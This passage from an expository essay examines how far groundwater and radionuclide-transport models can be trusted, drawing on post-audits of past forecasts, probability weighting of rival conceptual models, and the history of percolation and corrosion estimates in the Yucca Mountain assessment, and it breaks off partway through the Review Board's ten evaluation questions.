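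The uranium deposit at Koongarra in Australia gives the defenders some long-term evidence. Simple transport models, with inputs taken from a plausible range, roughly reproduced how far uranium had spread from the ore. In these models, the uranium had been moving for between half a million and a few million years, which agrees with independent evidence from the landscape. Adding more processes did not improve the match for uranium concentrations. Larsson and colleagues say that this falls short of strict validation, but it suggests that a simple model can roughly describe uranium transport over a million years at one well-studied site.

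The critics are therefore right that more than one model often fits the same data, though the glass beads show that this isn't always so. Defenders can claim support for models of particular processes, especially where someone predicted the result in advance or varied the conditions enough to make rival models predict different results, but a good fit at a complex site doesn't show that the conceptual model is correct.

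For cases where the data cannot tell models apart, INTRAVAL's participants suggested simulating repository conditions with every model that fits the data and comparing the results. If all the models predict doses far below the limit, the regulator may not need to know which is right, provided that they don't share an error like the one at Las Cruces. If only some predict doses within the limit, the developer knows which disagreement the next experiment has to settle. The Barcelona team's method could then show whether the experiment can settle it, before anyone pays for it.

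## How groundwater predictions turned out when checked years later

Most experiments in projects such as INTRAVAL lasted weeks or months, too short to show how well a calibrated model forecasts. Water managers, however, have used groundwater models since the 1960s to plan pumping and irrigation, and hydrologists have since compared some of those forecasts with what happened, in studies called post-audits.

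### What makes a post-audit fair

A groundwater forecast combines a model with assumptions about the future, such as how much water people will pump and how much rain will soak in. When the forecast is wrong, either may be at fault. A fair post-audit therefore runs the original model again with the pumping and recharge that occurred, and changes nothing else. If M(assumed) is the original forecast and M(actual) is the result of the rerun, the error splits into two parts:

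M(assumed) − observed = [M(assumed) − M(actual)] + [M(actual) − observed]

The first bracket is the error from the assumed future conditions, and the second is the error in the model. Both affect a planner who relied on the forecast, but only the second shows whether the model represents the aquifer.

The split is only as reliable as the records of what happened, and hydrologists often have to estimate pumping too. Water levels must also have had time to change by more than they normally fluctuate. Finally, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Andréassian quotes a 1996 definition by Refsgaard and Knudsen, under which modelers may call a site model validated if its errors outside the calibration period lie within acceptable limits.

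### Four American forecasts

In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) checked a forecast for two river basins in central Arizona. T. W. Anderson had calibrated the model against records from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast water-level changes over the next ten years. In 77 wells, the forecast changes correlated poorly with the measured ones. The forecast declines were too large by 73 feet (22 m) on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 m).

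The assumed total pumping was far too high, and Konikow found that this could account for the average error. But the forecast was not worst where the pumping estimates were worst, so wrong pumping probably does not explain the scatter. The average error was roughly 73 feet and the scatter around it 47 feet, so the average error contributes about 71% of the mean squared error. Removing it would still leave a typical error of 47 feet. Konikow suspected that the model was too simple, because it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land. The land sinks when pumping drains clay layers and they compact, and the water they release slows the fall in water levels.

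USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes a 1965 model that forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982 in the Blue River basin, a heavily irrigated part of Nebraska. The measured declines were similar in size to the forecast, though their pattern was more complex. But irrigators had pumped far more than the modelers assumed. With the actual pumping, the model would have forecast much larger declines than were measured.

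Two errors had canceled. The modelers had apparently set the storage coefficient too low. This is the volume of water that an aquifer releases from each square metre when its water level falls by one metre. If all the pumped water comes from storage, the average decline is

decline = volume pumped / (area × storage coefficient)

so halving both the pumping and the storage coefficient leaves the answer unchanged. The model also underestimated how much of the pumped water came from other sources, such as streams. Anyone who had compared only the forecast with the outcome would have given the model credit it had not earned.

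A forecast of groundwater saltiness in Colorado's Arkansas River valley failed because the model's calibration period was too short to tell a lasting trend from an ordinary fluctuation. In 1974, Konikow and Bredehoeft published a model of how irrigation affects the saltiness of the river and the groundwater beside it. They calibrated it on one year of data and forecast that the groundwater would become steadily saltier. Konikow and Person (1985), in *Assessment of long-term salinity changes in an irrigated stream-aquifer system*, compared the forecast with data from about ten years later and found no such rise.

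In California's Coachella Valley, conditions changed after the forecast was made. Since 1973, water agencies there had been letting Colorado River water soak into the ground through ponds. Swain calibrated a model on water levels from 1936 to 1968, tested it on the following years through 1974, and used it in 1978 to forecast the effects of the program. The agencies later increased the amount of water they diverted from 84,000 acre-feet in 1984 to 298,000 in 1986. Water levels near the ponds rose by 300 to 400 feet.

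Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, reran Swain's model with estimates of the actual pumping and recharge for 1979–86. At the start, they also replaced the constant water levels along the model's southeastern edge with measured ones, because real levels there were falling by 1 to 3 feet a year. In most of the wells they compared, the model did reasonably well until 1984, but then predicted a much larger rise than the wells showed.

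They saw three possible reasons: the aquifer let water through more easily than the model assumed, less water had reached it, or its storage coefficient was higher. Correcting for any of these would reduce the predicted rise. They eventually increased the thickness of water-filled ground near the ponds and raised the storage coefficient from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. Low values suit an aquifer beneath a layer that lets little water through, where extra water mainly raises the pressure. Under the ponds, the rising water had to fill empty pores. If no water flowed away sideways, adding a one-metre layer of water would raise the level by 50 m with a coefficient of 0.02, but by only 8 m with 0.125.

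The most relevant finding for a repository concerns the movement of salt. The river water contained more than 500 mg of dissolved solids per litre and the native groundwater about 200, so salinity could be used to trace the river water. Sparse data suggested that it moved much faster through the top of the aquifer than through the deeper parts. Swain's model could not show this because it averaged over the whole depth, and he had no record of salinity over time to calibrate it with. Reichard and Meadows also tried a version that confined all transport to the top 20% of the aquifer. With the same flow and porosity, water moves five times as fast through a fifth of the thickness.

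According to the USGS, post-audits commonly find that the original calibration period was too short to reveal important features of the aquifer. A process that hardly matters when people pump little may become important when they pump more. *Post Audit Analysis of a Groundwater Level Prediction Model* (2013) describes how infiltration at the Ravnik pumping site in Croatia was very low at first but slowly rose as pumping continued. A modeler with data from only the first years would have had no reason to expect the increase.

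In *The role of the postaudit in model validation* (1992), Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits and found that the forecasts had gone wrong because of errors in the conceptual model or in the assumed future conditions. They doubted that post-audits could validate models, and the cases above show why that is reasonable. A good result supports a model only at one site and under the pumping that occurred. If the pumping later changes, as at Coachella, the model is again untested for the new conditions. After a bad result, modelers revise the model, and the revised version has no forecasting record.

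### When the conceptual model was wrong

Modelers sometimes have to replace their basic picture of an aquifer, rather than just change a storage coefficient. The Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, one of Konikow and Bredehoeft's 1992 case histories, is an example. Early in the twentieth century, geologists thought that water entered this sandstone in the Black Hills and flowed east beneath shale that sealed it in. Later modelers found that large amounts of water could leak through the shale. Both pictures can account for the high water pressure in the wells, but water enters and leaves the aquifer in different places in each.

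Another of their cases, the bedded salt of New Mexico, involved an actual repository project for waste from weapons production. Planners had expected the salt to be almost dry, but brine seeped into the excavated rooms. A model in which brine flows slowly through the salt according to Darcy's law could match the measured seepage. But the brine might instead have come only from salt disturbed by the digging, in which case the seepage would eventually stop. A few years of measurements could not easily settle which explanation was right, although the answer affects how wet the waste will become.

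Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, explains that calibration gives little warning of such errors because modelers can often adequately calibrate a wrong or incomplete conceptual model. A classroom exercise published in 1988 gives this some support. Graduate students calibrated models by hand for an artificial case in which many of the aquifer's properties were known, then forecast water levels in pumping wells after a change to a river. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) reports that forecast quality was unrelated to how well the model was calibrated. Automatic methods may do better than manual trial and error, but they still adjust only the inputs that the modeler has included.

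In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) estimated that 20 to 30% of model analyses encounter a "surprise", which he defined as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. He based the figure on case histories, and the published work he cites includes the post-audits from Arizona, Nebraska, Colorado and the Coachella Valley. By his definition, the discovery of fast paths through fractures at Yucca Mountain was also a surprise.

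Bredehoeft called his data limited, and the percentage is rough. If he had found 8 surprises in 30 randomly chosen analyses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 46%. Nobody chose the actual cases at random, and hydrologists probably write about surprising sites more readily than ordinary ones, which would make the figure too high. But a surprise requires new data, so a wrong model at a site that nobody revisits counts as a success. Deciding whether new data overturn a concept or merely correct it also takes judgment. At Coachella, one hydrologist might call the rapid movement near the top of the aquifer a surprise and another might call it a refinement.

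Even so, the estimate makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that a model's underlying concept is wrong. Voss (2005), a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, summarized the claim as a failure in "roughly 25%" of analyses and noted that the resulting uncertainty is difficult to quantify. Bredehoeft recommended collecting as much data as possible by several different methods and remaining willing to change the concept. He thought that uncertainty about the concept becomes more serious in long-term predictions, but he did not conclude that models are unusable.

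A surprise does not always make a site less safe. Leakage through a shale might dilute a contaminant or delay it, and investigators who discover a fast path before licensing can still change the design. A surprise is damaging when it increases the release and is discovered too late to act on.

### Forecasts that held up

Some post-audits found better results. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system*, re-evaluated the predictions used to design a cleanup system at a military ammunition plant. The system contained the polluted water over the required area, although water levels changed less than the model had predicted. The model was good enough for the design despite this error, which is the kind of success that defenders of purpose-based validation have in mind.

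Another success comes from Silkeborg in Denmark, where engineers had to lower a shallow water table to build a motorway through the town. Design work ran from 2010 to 2013 and construction from 2013 to 2016, according to the Danish geological survey (GEUS, 2019). *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) reports that the volume of water pumped out was close to the original model's forecast. The post-audit team then revised the model's geology using what the excavations had exposed, and made a second revision that was also calibrated to the pumping data. The original model had underestimated the uncertainty in its forecast, compared with the uncertainty the team calculated from the revised models.

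The forecast was good even though the data hardly constrained some of the inputs. In the team's three calibrations, the 95% confidence range for how easily water passes through the glacial clay was between 6 and 35 orders of magnitude wide. The pumped volume presumably depended little on the clay. The model would have been almost useless for forecasting something that did, such as how long a contaminant would take to cross the clay.

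New geology cut the model's typical error in water levels over time from 2.4 m to 1.8 m, but calibrating the model to the pumping data as well raised the error to 2.3 m. A modeler who wants the best forecast of the effects of pumping may therefore have to accept a worse fit to ordinary water levels.

*Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions* recommends a procedure that would have made the older cases easier to interpret. Modelers test the original forecast against new data, estimate the original model's uncertainty, revise the conceptual model and the calibration, and then estimate the uncertainty of the revised model's predictions. The second step matters most for a repository, because a regulator needs to know whether the stated range reflected the real uncertainty as well as whether the central forecast was close. One good forecast cannot show that the range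 was realistic, since a range that is much too narrow can still contain the outcome by luck.

### From pumped aquifers to a repository

The 2023 paper cites only about ten earlier post-audits, which cover a very small fraction of all groundwater models. Selection could bias this sample in either direction. It could make models look worse than they are, because researchers may prefer to publish instructive failures. It could also make them look better, because agencies have little reason to pay for studies that might embarrass them, and because modelers had more data to begin with at sites with enough wells for a post-audit. The sample is enough to show that competent modelers can make serious errors, but not to reliably estimate how often they do.

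The longer time scale of repository predictions is a reason to trust them less. In Arizona, modelers had 40 years of records for a ten-year forecast and still made large errors. Even the longest post-audits cover only decades. One from 2012, by Karlsen and colleagues, covers 50 years of artificial recharge in the dunes that supply Amsterdam with water, or 0.5% of 10,000 years. Repository modelers can extend the record by dating old groundwater and studying natural analogues, but neither provides a series of measurements like that from a monitored well.

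Errors do not always grow with time, however. The storage coefficient, which was wrong in both Nebraska and California, controls how quickly water levels respond to a change. It no longer affects the levels once they are steady, so it does not appear in the steady-state formulas for aquifers A, B and C. An error in it could make a ten-year forecast of water levels badly wrong but have little effect on a forecast of slow, steady flow past a repository. This holds only while the flow stays steady, and a change of climate would disturb it.

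Repository modelers also have less need to guess what people will do. Wrong assumptions about pumping explain the average error in Arizona and half of the canceling errors in Nebraska. At Yucca Mountain, the rules specify how much water the farmers use, so a wrong guess about their use would not count as an error in the calculation. But future rainfall and infiltration remain uncertain.

On the other hand, decades of pumping lower the water level in an aquifer by many metres, and the response at each well gives the modeler information about the rock. The water level near a proposed repository may have hardly changed during the years of study, so the modeler has much less to calibrate against. Heat from the waste will then create conditions that are new to the site, and post-audits show that models are least accurate under new conditions.

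Most of these post-audits checked water levels, but a repository's safety depends on how fast and how far radionuclides travel, which is harder to predict, as the salt at Coachella showed. A few post-audits have examined contaminants, including a 1982 check of a model of radioactive and chemical waste in Idaho's Snake River Plain aquifer. None of this evidence bears on how waste packages corrode.

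A repository applicant can tolerate larger errors than a water manager, because the applicant only has to show that the dose stays below a limit, while the water manager may need to predict a decline in water level to within a few metres. The storage coefficient in the Coachella model was too low by a factor of 5 to 7.5. If an error of that size raised the dose by the same factor, a dose calculated at one-fiftieth of the limit would still be below it. But an unsuspected fast path could shorten the travel time by a much larger factor, and the post-audits give no upper bound on such an error.

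## Whether probabilities can cover a wrong conceptual model

Post-audits show that competent modelers can have the wrong conceptual model of an aquifer. One response is to give that possibility a probability and include it in the calculation like any other uncertainty, but the probabilities come from the models that may be wrong.

The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) distinguished two kinds of uncertainty in the Yucca Mountain assessment, which by then had about 50 models and submodels and 1,000 parameters. Parameter uncertainty concerns a model's input values and usually comes from limited data. Conceptual uncertainty concerns whether the model has the right processes and structure, and comes from not understanding those processes well enough. The Board called conceptual uncertainty "both especially difficult and especially important".

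### What sampling leaves out

The spread of results from a Monte Carlo run shows how much the answer depends on the inputs the analysts varied. But every calculation in the run uses the same equations and the same arrangement of rock. If the equations allow water to move only through pores, no choice of pore properties will produce rapid flow down a fracture.

The result is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of exceeding the limit if the model's structure is right. *Yucca Mountain Project total-system performance assessment preliminary analyses*, an overview of the 1991 assessment, acknowledged such a condition when it called the outcomes reasonable "based on our current understanding of the site".

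To remove the condition, analysts have to list the candidate models, give each model Mₖ a weight wₖ for how probable it is, and add up the results:

P(exceeding the limit) = Σ wₖ × P(exceeding the limit | Mₖ)

The weights must sum to 1. Suppose that model A gives a 0.001 chance of exceeding the limit and model B gives 0.30, and that the analysts think B has only a 5% chance of being right. Then

P = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.00095 + 0.015 ≈ 0.016

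Model B supplies about 94% of the total risk, although the analysts consider that model unlikely. If they had used only model A, they would have reported a risk one-sixteenth as large, and running A more times would not have revealed the mistake. A million runs would put about 1,000 results over the limit, confirming the figure of 0.001 very precisely.

The total risk depends mostly on the weight given to B. It is about 0.004 if the weight is 0.01, and about 0.06 if the weight is 0.2. Better data on A's inputs would hardly help, since even reducing A's risk to zero would lower the total only from 0.016 to 0.015. The analysts would learn much more from an experiment that could tell A from B.

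The 1.6% total is also easy to misread, because it is not the chance of exceeding the limit under either model. There is only one mountain, and that chance is 0.1% if model A is right and 30% if model B is right. A regulator should therefore see both figures and the weight given to each model, as well as the total.

### Three ways to handle rival models

The simplest method is to run the rival models side by side. *TSPA 1991* (Barnard, Wilson and colleagues, 1992) used two models of water flow because the site data were incomplete. One treated fractures and pores as a single material, so that nearly all the water stayed in the pores until they were almost full. The other, called the "weeps" model, included flow down fractures but left out the pores. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2013) describes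 the weeps model as a series of assumptions rather than a model of a physical process. The analysts let one of its inputs, the fraction of fractures that connect the surface to the water table, take any value from 0 to 1.

If one model meets the limit and another fails, somebody has to judge how seriously to take the failure. The models may also share a mistake, as those of the Las Cruces trench did. Both of the 1991 models used the same range for the amount of water moving down through the mountain, based on a concept in which most of the water never reached the repository. Comparing them tested only the assumptions about how the water moved and left the shared assumption about its amount untested.

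Analysts can get weights through expert elicitation, in which they interview specialists, ask them for probabilities and reasons, and combine the answers. This can bring in knowledge that no data set contains, but specialists who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake. Budnitz, Ewing and colleagues (1999), in *Peer Review of the Total System Performance Assessment-Viability Assessment*, advised analysts not to turn to expert opinion first when they could get measurements in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. They also found that the sensitivity analyses in the 1998 assessment often did not directly address the choice of conceptual model.

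Bayesian model averaging uses data to adjust the weights. It extends the rule used earlier for the odds of aquifer A against aquifer B to any number of models, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

wₖ(after) = wₖ(before) × P(data | Mₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(before) × P(data | Mⱼ)

If the analysts in the example found evidence 19 times as probable under B as under A, B's weight would rise from 5% to 50% and the chance of exceeding the limit to about 0.15. When the models fit the data equally well, as aquifers A and B fitted the water levels, the result depends on the weights the analysts started with.

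Like the earlier odds, all three methods cover only the models that somebody has proposed. Their weights sum to 1, so every other model gets a weight of zero, which no observation can raise. Critics conclude that the weights mean little if the list of models may be incomplete.

Analysts could reserve some probability for the case where none of their models is right, but they would have no model for estimating how often the repository fails in that case. If they reserved 10% in the example above, the total probability of failure could be anything from 0.014 to 0.114. Bredehoeft's rough estimate of how often hydrologists encounter surprises might suggest reserving 25%, which would widen the range to 0.012 to 0.262.

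Defenders of weighting can reply that an assessor who uses a single model also assigns weights, 1 to that model and 0 to all the others. This is a good reason to include rival models, but it does not make the combined probability reliable. The weights are more useful for finding which disagreement matters most than for calculating a final probability.

### Early estimates of percolation

Yucca Mountain shows how a conceptual error can affect the probabilities. The quantity at issue was percolation, the water moving down through the rock to the repository. It starts as infiltration, the rain and snowmelt that sink too deep to evaporate or feed plants. Percolation is expressed as a depth, with 1 mm a year equal to one litre per square metre a year. The EPA noted that nobody could measure it at the site directly and reliably, so all the figures are indirect estimates.

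*Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, by Flint, Flint and colleagues, traces how estimates of the water entering the mountain changed. In the first detailed model, published in 1983, Scott and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the yearly precipitation, or 6 mm, sank into the mountain. They thought it moved down through fractures in the repository rock.

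A year later, Montazer and Wilson proposed a different model. Up to 4.5 mm of water would infiltrate, but about 4 mm of it would flow sideways in a porous layer above the repository and drain down faults, leaving only about 0.5 mm to seep through the pores of the repository rock. In 1985 Wang and Narasimhan added a theory in which water could not flow down fractures until the rock around them was saturated. According to Flint and colleagues, most hydrologists on the project worked from these ideas for the next ten years.

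The range of the input, 0.1 to 0.5 mm a year, looked like parameter uncertainty, but it also depended on the disputed concept. In 1984, simulations at Sandia showed that at most 0.5 mm of water a year could pass through the rock if its pores stayed only 50 to 70% full, as measurements had found. That limit holds if water fills the pores before it enters the fractures. If water can run down fractures past half-empty pores, the same measurements are compatible with much more flow.

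Rechard and colleagues report that the 1984 assessment used that range for the present climate and tried 5 and 20 mm for a wetter future. The assessment therefore included a flow close to later estimates for today's climate, but assigned it to the wetter future climate.

The 1991 analysts represented percolation with a probability distribution. Flint and colleagues report that the analysts gave an 80% chance that percolation was below 1 mm a year and less than a 1% chance that it was above 3 mm. Rechard and colleagues instead describe an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 mm, which would give a 5% chance of more than 3 mm. In both accounts, the chance of more than 5 mm was less than 1%, even though the distribution was supposed to allow for a wetter climate in the next 10,000 years.

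Some evidence already pointed to more water. A 1982 study of underground temperatures had estimated a flow of 8 mm a year through the repository rock. Experimental data also suggested that the rock was much wetter than in the low-flow simulations. In 1986 Rulon and colleagues built the first two-dimensional model of flow through the unsaturated rock. They found that when infiltration was less than 1 mm a year, up to half of it flowed sideways. At 4.5 mm a year, the rate Montazer and Wilson had assumed, only about 1 mm did, so the porous layer gave the rock below little protection.

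Model averaging could have helped, because the rival conceptual model had already been published. If the 1991 analysts had given a 10% weight to the 1983 model, in which percolation was about 6 mm a year, their estimated probability that percolation exceeded 3 mm a year would have risen from under 1% to about 11%.

### Why the estimates rose

In 1986 the Department of Energy stopped most site studies because of concerns about the quality assurance of the data, and it did not let them resume until late 1991. Researchers then drilled additional shallow boreholes and used them to measure how far water sank after rain. Water sank deepest where the soil was thin, on ridges and slopes, and hardly at all where the soil was deep, except in channels that carried heavy runoff. The table gives the main estimates reported by Flint and colleagues and by Rechard and colleagues.

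| Estimate | Average (mm a year) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 concept | 6 | Infiltration, then flow down fractures |
| 1984 concept | 0.5 | Percolation left after most water flows sideways |
| 1991 assessment | 1 | Percolation just above the repository |
| First three-dimensional site model, 1992 | 0.1 | Infiltration, assumed uniform |
| 1994 map | 1.4 | Infiltration over the site |
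| 1995 map | 11.6 | Infiltration over a larger area |
| 1996 model | 4.5 | Infiltration around the repository |
| 2000 concept | 5 to 10 | Infiltration over the repository |

When modelers put the new infiltration maps into their flow models, the simulated rock became saturated, which contradicted the measurements. Some responded by scaling the infiltration down. In 1995, for example, Robinson and colleagues reduced the average to 1 mm a year, but warned that there was too much evidence of higher rates to ignore.

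Others changed the flow model to represent fractures and pores as two overlapping networks, each with its own water pressure, and limited how much water could pass between them. In 1995, Ho and colleagues limited this flow by making the simulated contact area between fractures and pores a hundred times smaller. Two years later, Ho suggested reducing the area by a factor of at least ten thousand. Water in the model could then run down the fractures without soaking the rock beside them.

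Such a large change in a quantity that can't be observed directly deserves suspicion, because it could look like an adjustment made to save the new concept. But laboratory and theoretical work had shown that water often runs down a fracture in narrow channels, not as a sheet, so it touches much less of the rock. Estimates from underground temperatures and from pockets of trapped water also gave percolation rates of 5 to 10 mm a year.

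The new concept cut the estimated time for water to travel through the unsaturated rock from about 100,000 years to less than 10,000. That would have greatly weakened a developer's argument that slow-moving water would protect people for 10,000 years.

### Chlorine-36 in the tunnel

In the 1990s, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory looked for fast-moving water more directly. Nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s and 1960s had turned some of the chlorine in seawater into radioactive chlorine-36, which spread through the atmosphere and fell around the world. Finding this "bomb-pulse" chlorine deep in the mountain would mean some water had reached that depth within a few decades.

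*Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility at Yucca* reports the ratio of chlorine-36 to all chloride in salts rinsed from rock in the exploratory tunnel's walls. It treats ratios above 1,250 × 10⁻¹⁵ as a sign that water carried fallout to the rock in less than 40 years. In 1996 the Las Vegas Sun reported early finds at five places along the first 3,400 m of the tunnel.

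The U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) gives a later total of 37 samples out of 288 (13%) with ratios above the threshold, at depths of 200 to 300 m. The team took many samples at faults and fractures, where fast flow was most likely, so the 13% is not an estimate of how much of the rock contained young water.

Flint and colleagues describe the conditions that would explain the finds. A fault had to break through the porous layer above the repository, the soil had to be less than about 3 m deep, and at least 1 to 2 mm of water a year had to sink in. They thought only a small fraction of the water took these fast paths.

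Because the finding was so important, the Department of Energy asked the Geological Survey to check it with new samples. Workers drilled 50 boreholes across two zones of the tunnel where Los Alamos had found many high ratios. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the first measurements and found ratios of only 47 to 248 × 10⁻¹⁵. But its method pulverized the samples and released too much old chloride from the rock, which lowered the ratios. The teams then agreed to soak the rock gently for one hour.

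Even with the gentler method, the second team found no bomb-pulse chlorine. The ratios in 34 samples from around the Sundance fault ranged from 137 to 615 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both teams also analyzed core from a short side tunnel near the fault. The second team's six samples had ratios of 226 to 717 × 10⁻¹⁵, while Los Alamos's seven had ratios of 1,016 to 8,558 × 10⁻¹⁵.

When the U.S. Geological Survey prepared the rinse water and both laboratories processed it separately, their results agreed. The disagreement therefore probably arose earlier, in the choice, handling or crushing of the rock. The Geological Survey report recommended checking the tunnel and the laboratories for contamination, and doing another independent study with new samples.

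Tritium, another product of the bomb tests, gave some independent support for fast flow. The Geological Survey counted water as modern if it contained at least 2.0 tritium units, while Los Alamos used a threshold of 1.4. Samples from the two fault zones contained up to 2.6 units, and samples from a second tunnel contained up to 10.3. Some water therefore appeared modern by either standard, but more locations appeared to have modern water under the lower threshold.

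The failed replication weakens the chlorine evidence without reversing it. Suppose the Los Alamos results had an 80% chance of occurring if fast paths existed, and a 10% chance of occurring through contamination if they did not. The results would then raise the weight on fast paths from 5% to about 30%. If the failed replication led analysts to put the chance of contamination at 40%, the same results would raise the weight only to about 10%. These chances are invented, and the calculation leaves out the tritium evidence.

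The higher percolation estimates do not depend on the chlorine data, because they are also based on evidence from boreholes, temperatures and trapped water. Even if contamination caused every high chlorine ratio, average percolation could still be 5 to 10 mm a year. Finding a few fast paths would not establish an average that high.

The department's modelers dealt with the conflict by assuming that fast paths existed. In March 2003 the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board recognized that this was an attempt to make the contradiction less relevant, but it still wanted the department to resolve the contradiction and find out whether the paths were real and how much water they carried. It also warned that having two department-supported teams with conflicting results hurt the program's credibility. The modelers' assumption is a sensible precaution in a dose calculation, but it does not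 show that they understand how water moves through the mountain.

### Adapted, or confidently wrong

The department's defenders can argue that it revised the assessment as it should have. Its own researchers collected the evidence against the low estimates, and its modelers adopted fracture flow about ten years before the license application. Barnard and colleagues also said in 1992 that their study relied on incomplete data and was not a definitive judgment of the site. Flint and colleagues write that the later flow models agree with many kinds of independently collected data, but they call their own concept "by no means the final word".

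Critics can answer that the earlier assessment was confidently wrong. The 1991 analysts gave less than a 1% chance to percolation rates that their colleagues accepted within a decade. The concept closest to the later concept had appeared in 1983, and some modelers kept reducing the infiltration estimates to fit their models. *Questioning the conceptual model* (Harper, 2022) uses Yucca Mountain to warn geoscientists against assuming an incorrect conceptual model.

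Both readings fit the record because one judges the program and the other judges its 1991 probabilities. The program corrected itself, which is a reason to trust an organization that keeps testing its models. But the 1991 probabilities were much too narrow, and a regulator relying on them at the time could not have known that the estimate would soon rise at least fivefold. Changing the concept required new boreholes, a tunnel and years of measurements, and more runs of the old model would not have done it.

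An applicant could make this kind of error easier to see by showing how often later estimates fell inside its earlier published ranges. Ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value deserve some trust if nine out of ten later estimates fall inside them. The range for percolation at Yucca Mountain failed that test. In 2002 the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board observed that some problem areas still changed substantially with each version of the assessment. This record is a reason to widen the ranges, but no one can tell from it by how much, because the next conceptual error may be larger than the last.

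## Whether the Yucca Mountain assessment earned confidence

Later data revealed the error in the percolation estimates, but many other parts of the assessment could not be checked this way before a decision was due. Politicians and regulators therefore relied on outside experts to judge how well the evidence supported the models. The peer review panel judged the Department of Energy's 1998 assessment, and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which Congress created in 1987, followed the work until the license application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff then evaluated the application and was much more satisfied than the Board.

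### The panel's verdict in 1999

Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist who later chaired the Review Board, was one of the panel's six members and signed its criticisms. Budnitz and colleagues found that the 1998 assessment, taken as a whole, was unlikely to describe the repository's probable behavior, and they advised caution in any decision based on it. They approved of the overall method, praised the clarity of the reports, and accepted some results, such as the finding that a volcanic eruption through the repository would add little to the dose. But they objected to the evidence for the component models.

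They said a credible assessment would have needed models that capture the important processes, adequate data, a demonstrable account of how the models connect, and adequate tests of the modeled behavior. They found partial successes and important deficiencies in all four areas.

The panel blamed much of this on the difficulty of the problem, but also on the department's failure to complete research that it could have done. The expected path of the groundwater to Amargosa Valley had a stretch of 10 km or more with no boreholes, so more than half of the path below the water table was uncharacterized. Spent fuel made up over 90% of the waste, yet the model of how it corrodes was only a curve fitted to measurements. The panel thought that experiments could give this model a better basis, a criticism within Ewing's own field. The computer program for package corrosion, by contrast, was much more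 detailed than the available data justified.

The panel accepted that nobody could test the full assessment, but thought many of the component models were testable. It found no convincing direct measurements even where testing was feasible. It wanted some experiments designed specifically to challenge the conceptual models.

Budnitz and colleagues added that the license application would have a "significantly different" objective. Congress had asked how the repository would probably behave, but an applicant has to show with reasonable assurance that the repository will comply with the limits.

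### A few years of corrosion data

By 2000 the department's model predicted that no package would fail in the first 10,000 years unless magma reached the repository. The low doses predicted for that period therefore depended on Alloy 22, the corrosion-resistant metal on the outside of the packages. In the department's studies, the package was the only barrier whose failure alone raised the dose above the limit.

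Alloy 22 resists corrosion because an extremely thin film, called the passive layer, forms on its surface and protects the metal beneath. The shell was 2 cm thick. If it corrodes evenly, it lasts for T years only if the rate stays below

r = 20 mm / T

Corrosion at 2 micrometres a year would remove 20 millimetres of metal in 10,000 years. At 0.02 micrometres a year, it would take a million years. A five-year test at the lower rate removes 0.1 micrometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Careful experimenters can measure that loss, but they can't infer from it whether the metal's protective film will still work in the year 3000.

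In September 2000 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board called the extrapolation from several years to tens of thousands of years a matter of "great concern". It named three ways the metal's protective film might eventually fail. Microscopic defects could accumulate as the film advances into the metal, corrosion products could build up on the film, or the metal's electrical potential could drift upward until the film starts to dissolve. The Board wanted the Department of Energy to understand these mechanisms and to find ancient examples of such films surviving in harsh conditions.

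Experience with alloys that rely on passive films went back only about a century, and experience with Alloy 22 and similar alloys only several decades. The department considered metallic meteorites and josephinite, a rock that contains natural metal, as possible analogues, but by early 2002 nobody had confirmed that either was suitable. In February 2001, its contractor set up the Waste Package Materials Performance Peer Review Panel to examine the basis for the corrosion predictions.

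The Board's other main objection in 2000 was to the structure of the safety case, which rested on six "pillars": the performance assessment, safety margins, defense-in-depth (the claim that safety does not depend on any single barrier), an analysis of disruptive events, natural analogues, and performance confirmation. The Board pointed out that the first four all depended on the performance assessment. A safety margin, for example, is the gap between the dose limit and the dose the model calculates, and the department studied defense-in-depth by removing barriers from the same model. An error in the corrosion model would therefore make all four wrong.

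Four of the pillars relied on the model, so together they gave little more support than one would have alone. The other two were independent of the model but weak, because the department had done very little with natural analogues and performance confirmation was still only a plan.

The Board also found a contradiction between the models and the argument for the design. The department favored a repository hotter than the boiling point of water, largely because the heat would drive water away from the tunnels. But one of its models predicted seepage into the tunnels when they were hottest, because its input came from a point 5 m above them, where heat had collected a lot of water.

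### "Weak to moderate"

In January 2002 the Secretary of Energy announced that he intended to recommend the site. Two weeks later the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board sent him and Congress its judgment of the technical work. It had divided the assessment into 11 parts, from water flow above the tunnels to earthquakes and magma, and asked the same ten questions about each. In shortened form, they were:

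1. Do the models, and the links between them, have a sound basis?
2. Have the analysts identified, quantified and clearly described the uncertainties and conservatisms?
3. Have they gathered enough data by appropriate methods?
4. Have they documented and justified their assumptions and expert judgments?
5. Have they verified or tested the models' predictions?
6. Have they collected and evaluated data that could challenge the prevailing interpretation?
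7. Have they evaluated alternative models and recorded why they preferred the ones they used?
8. Is there a valid scientific basis for extrapolating over long times or distances?
9. Can engineers build the repository and packages so that the barriers work as expected?
10. Have the analysts used evidence that does not come from the performance assessment?

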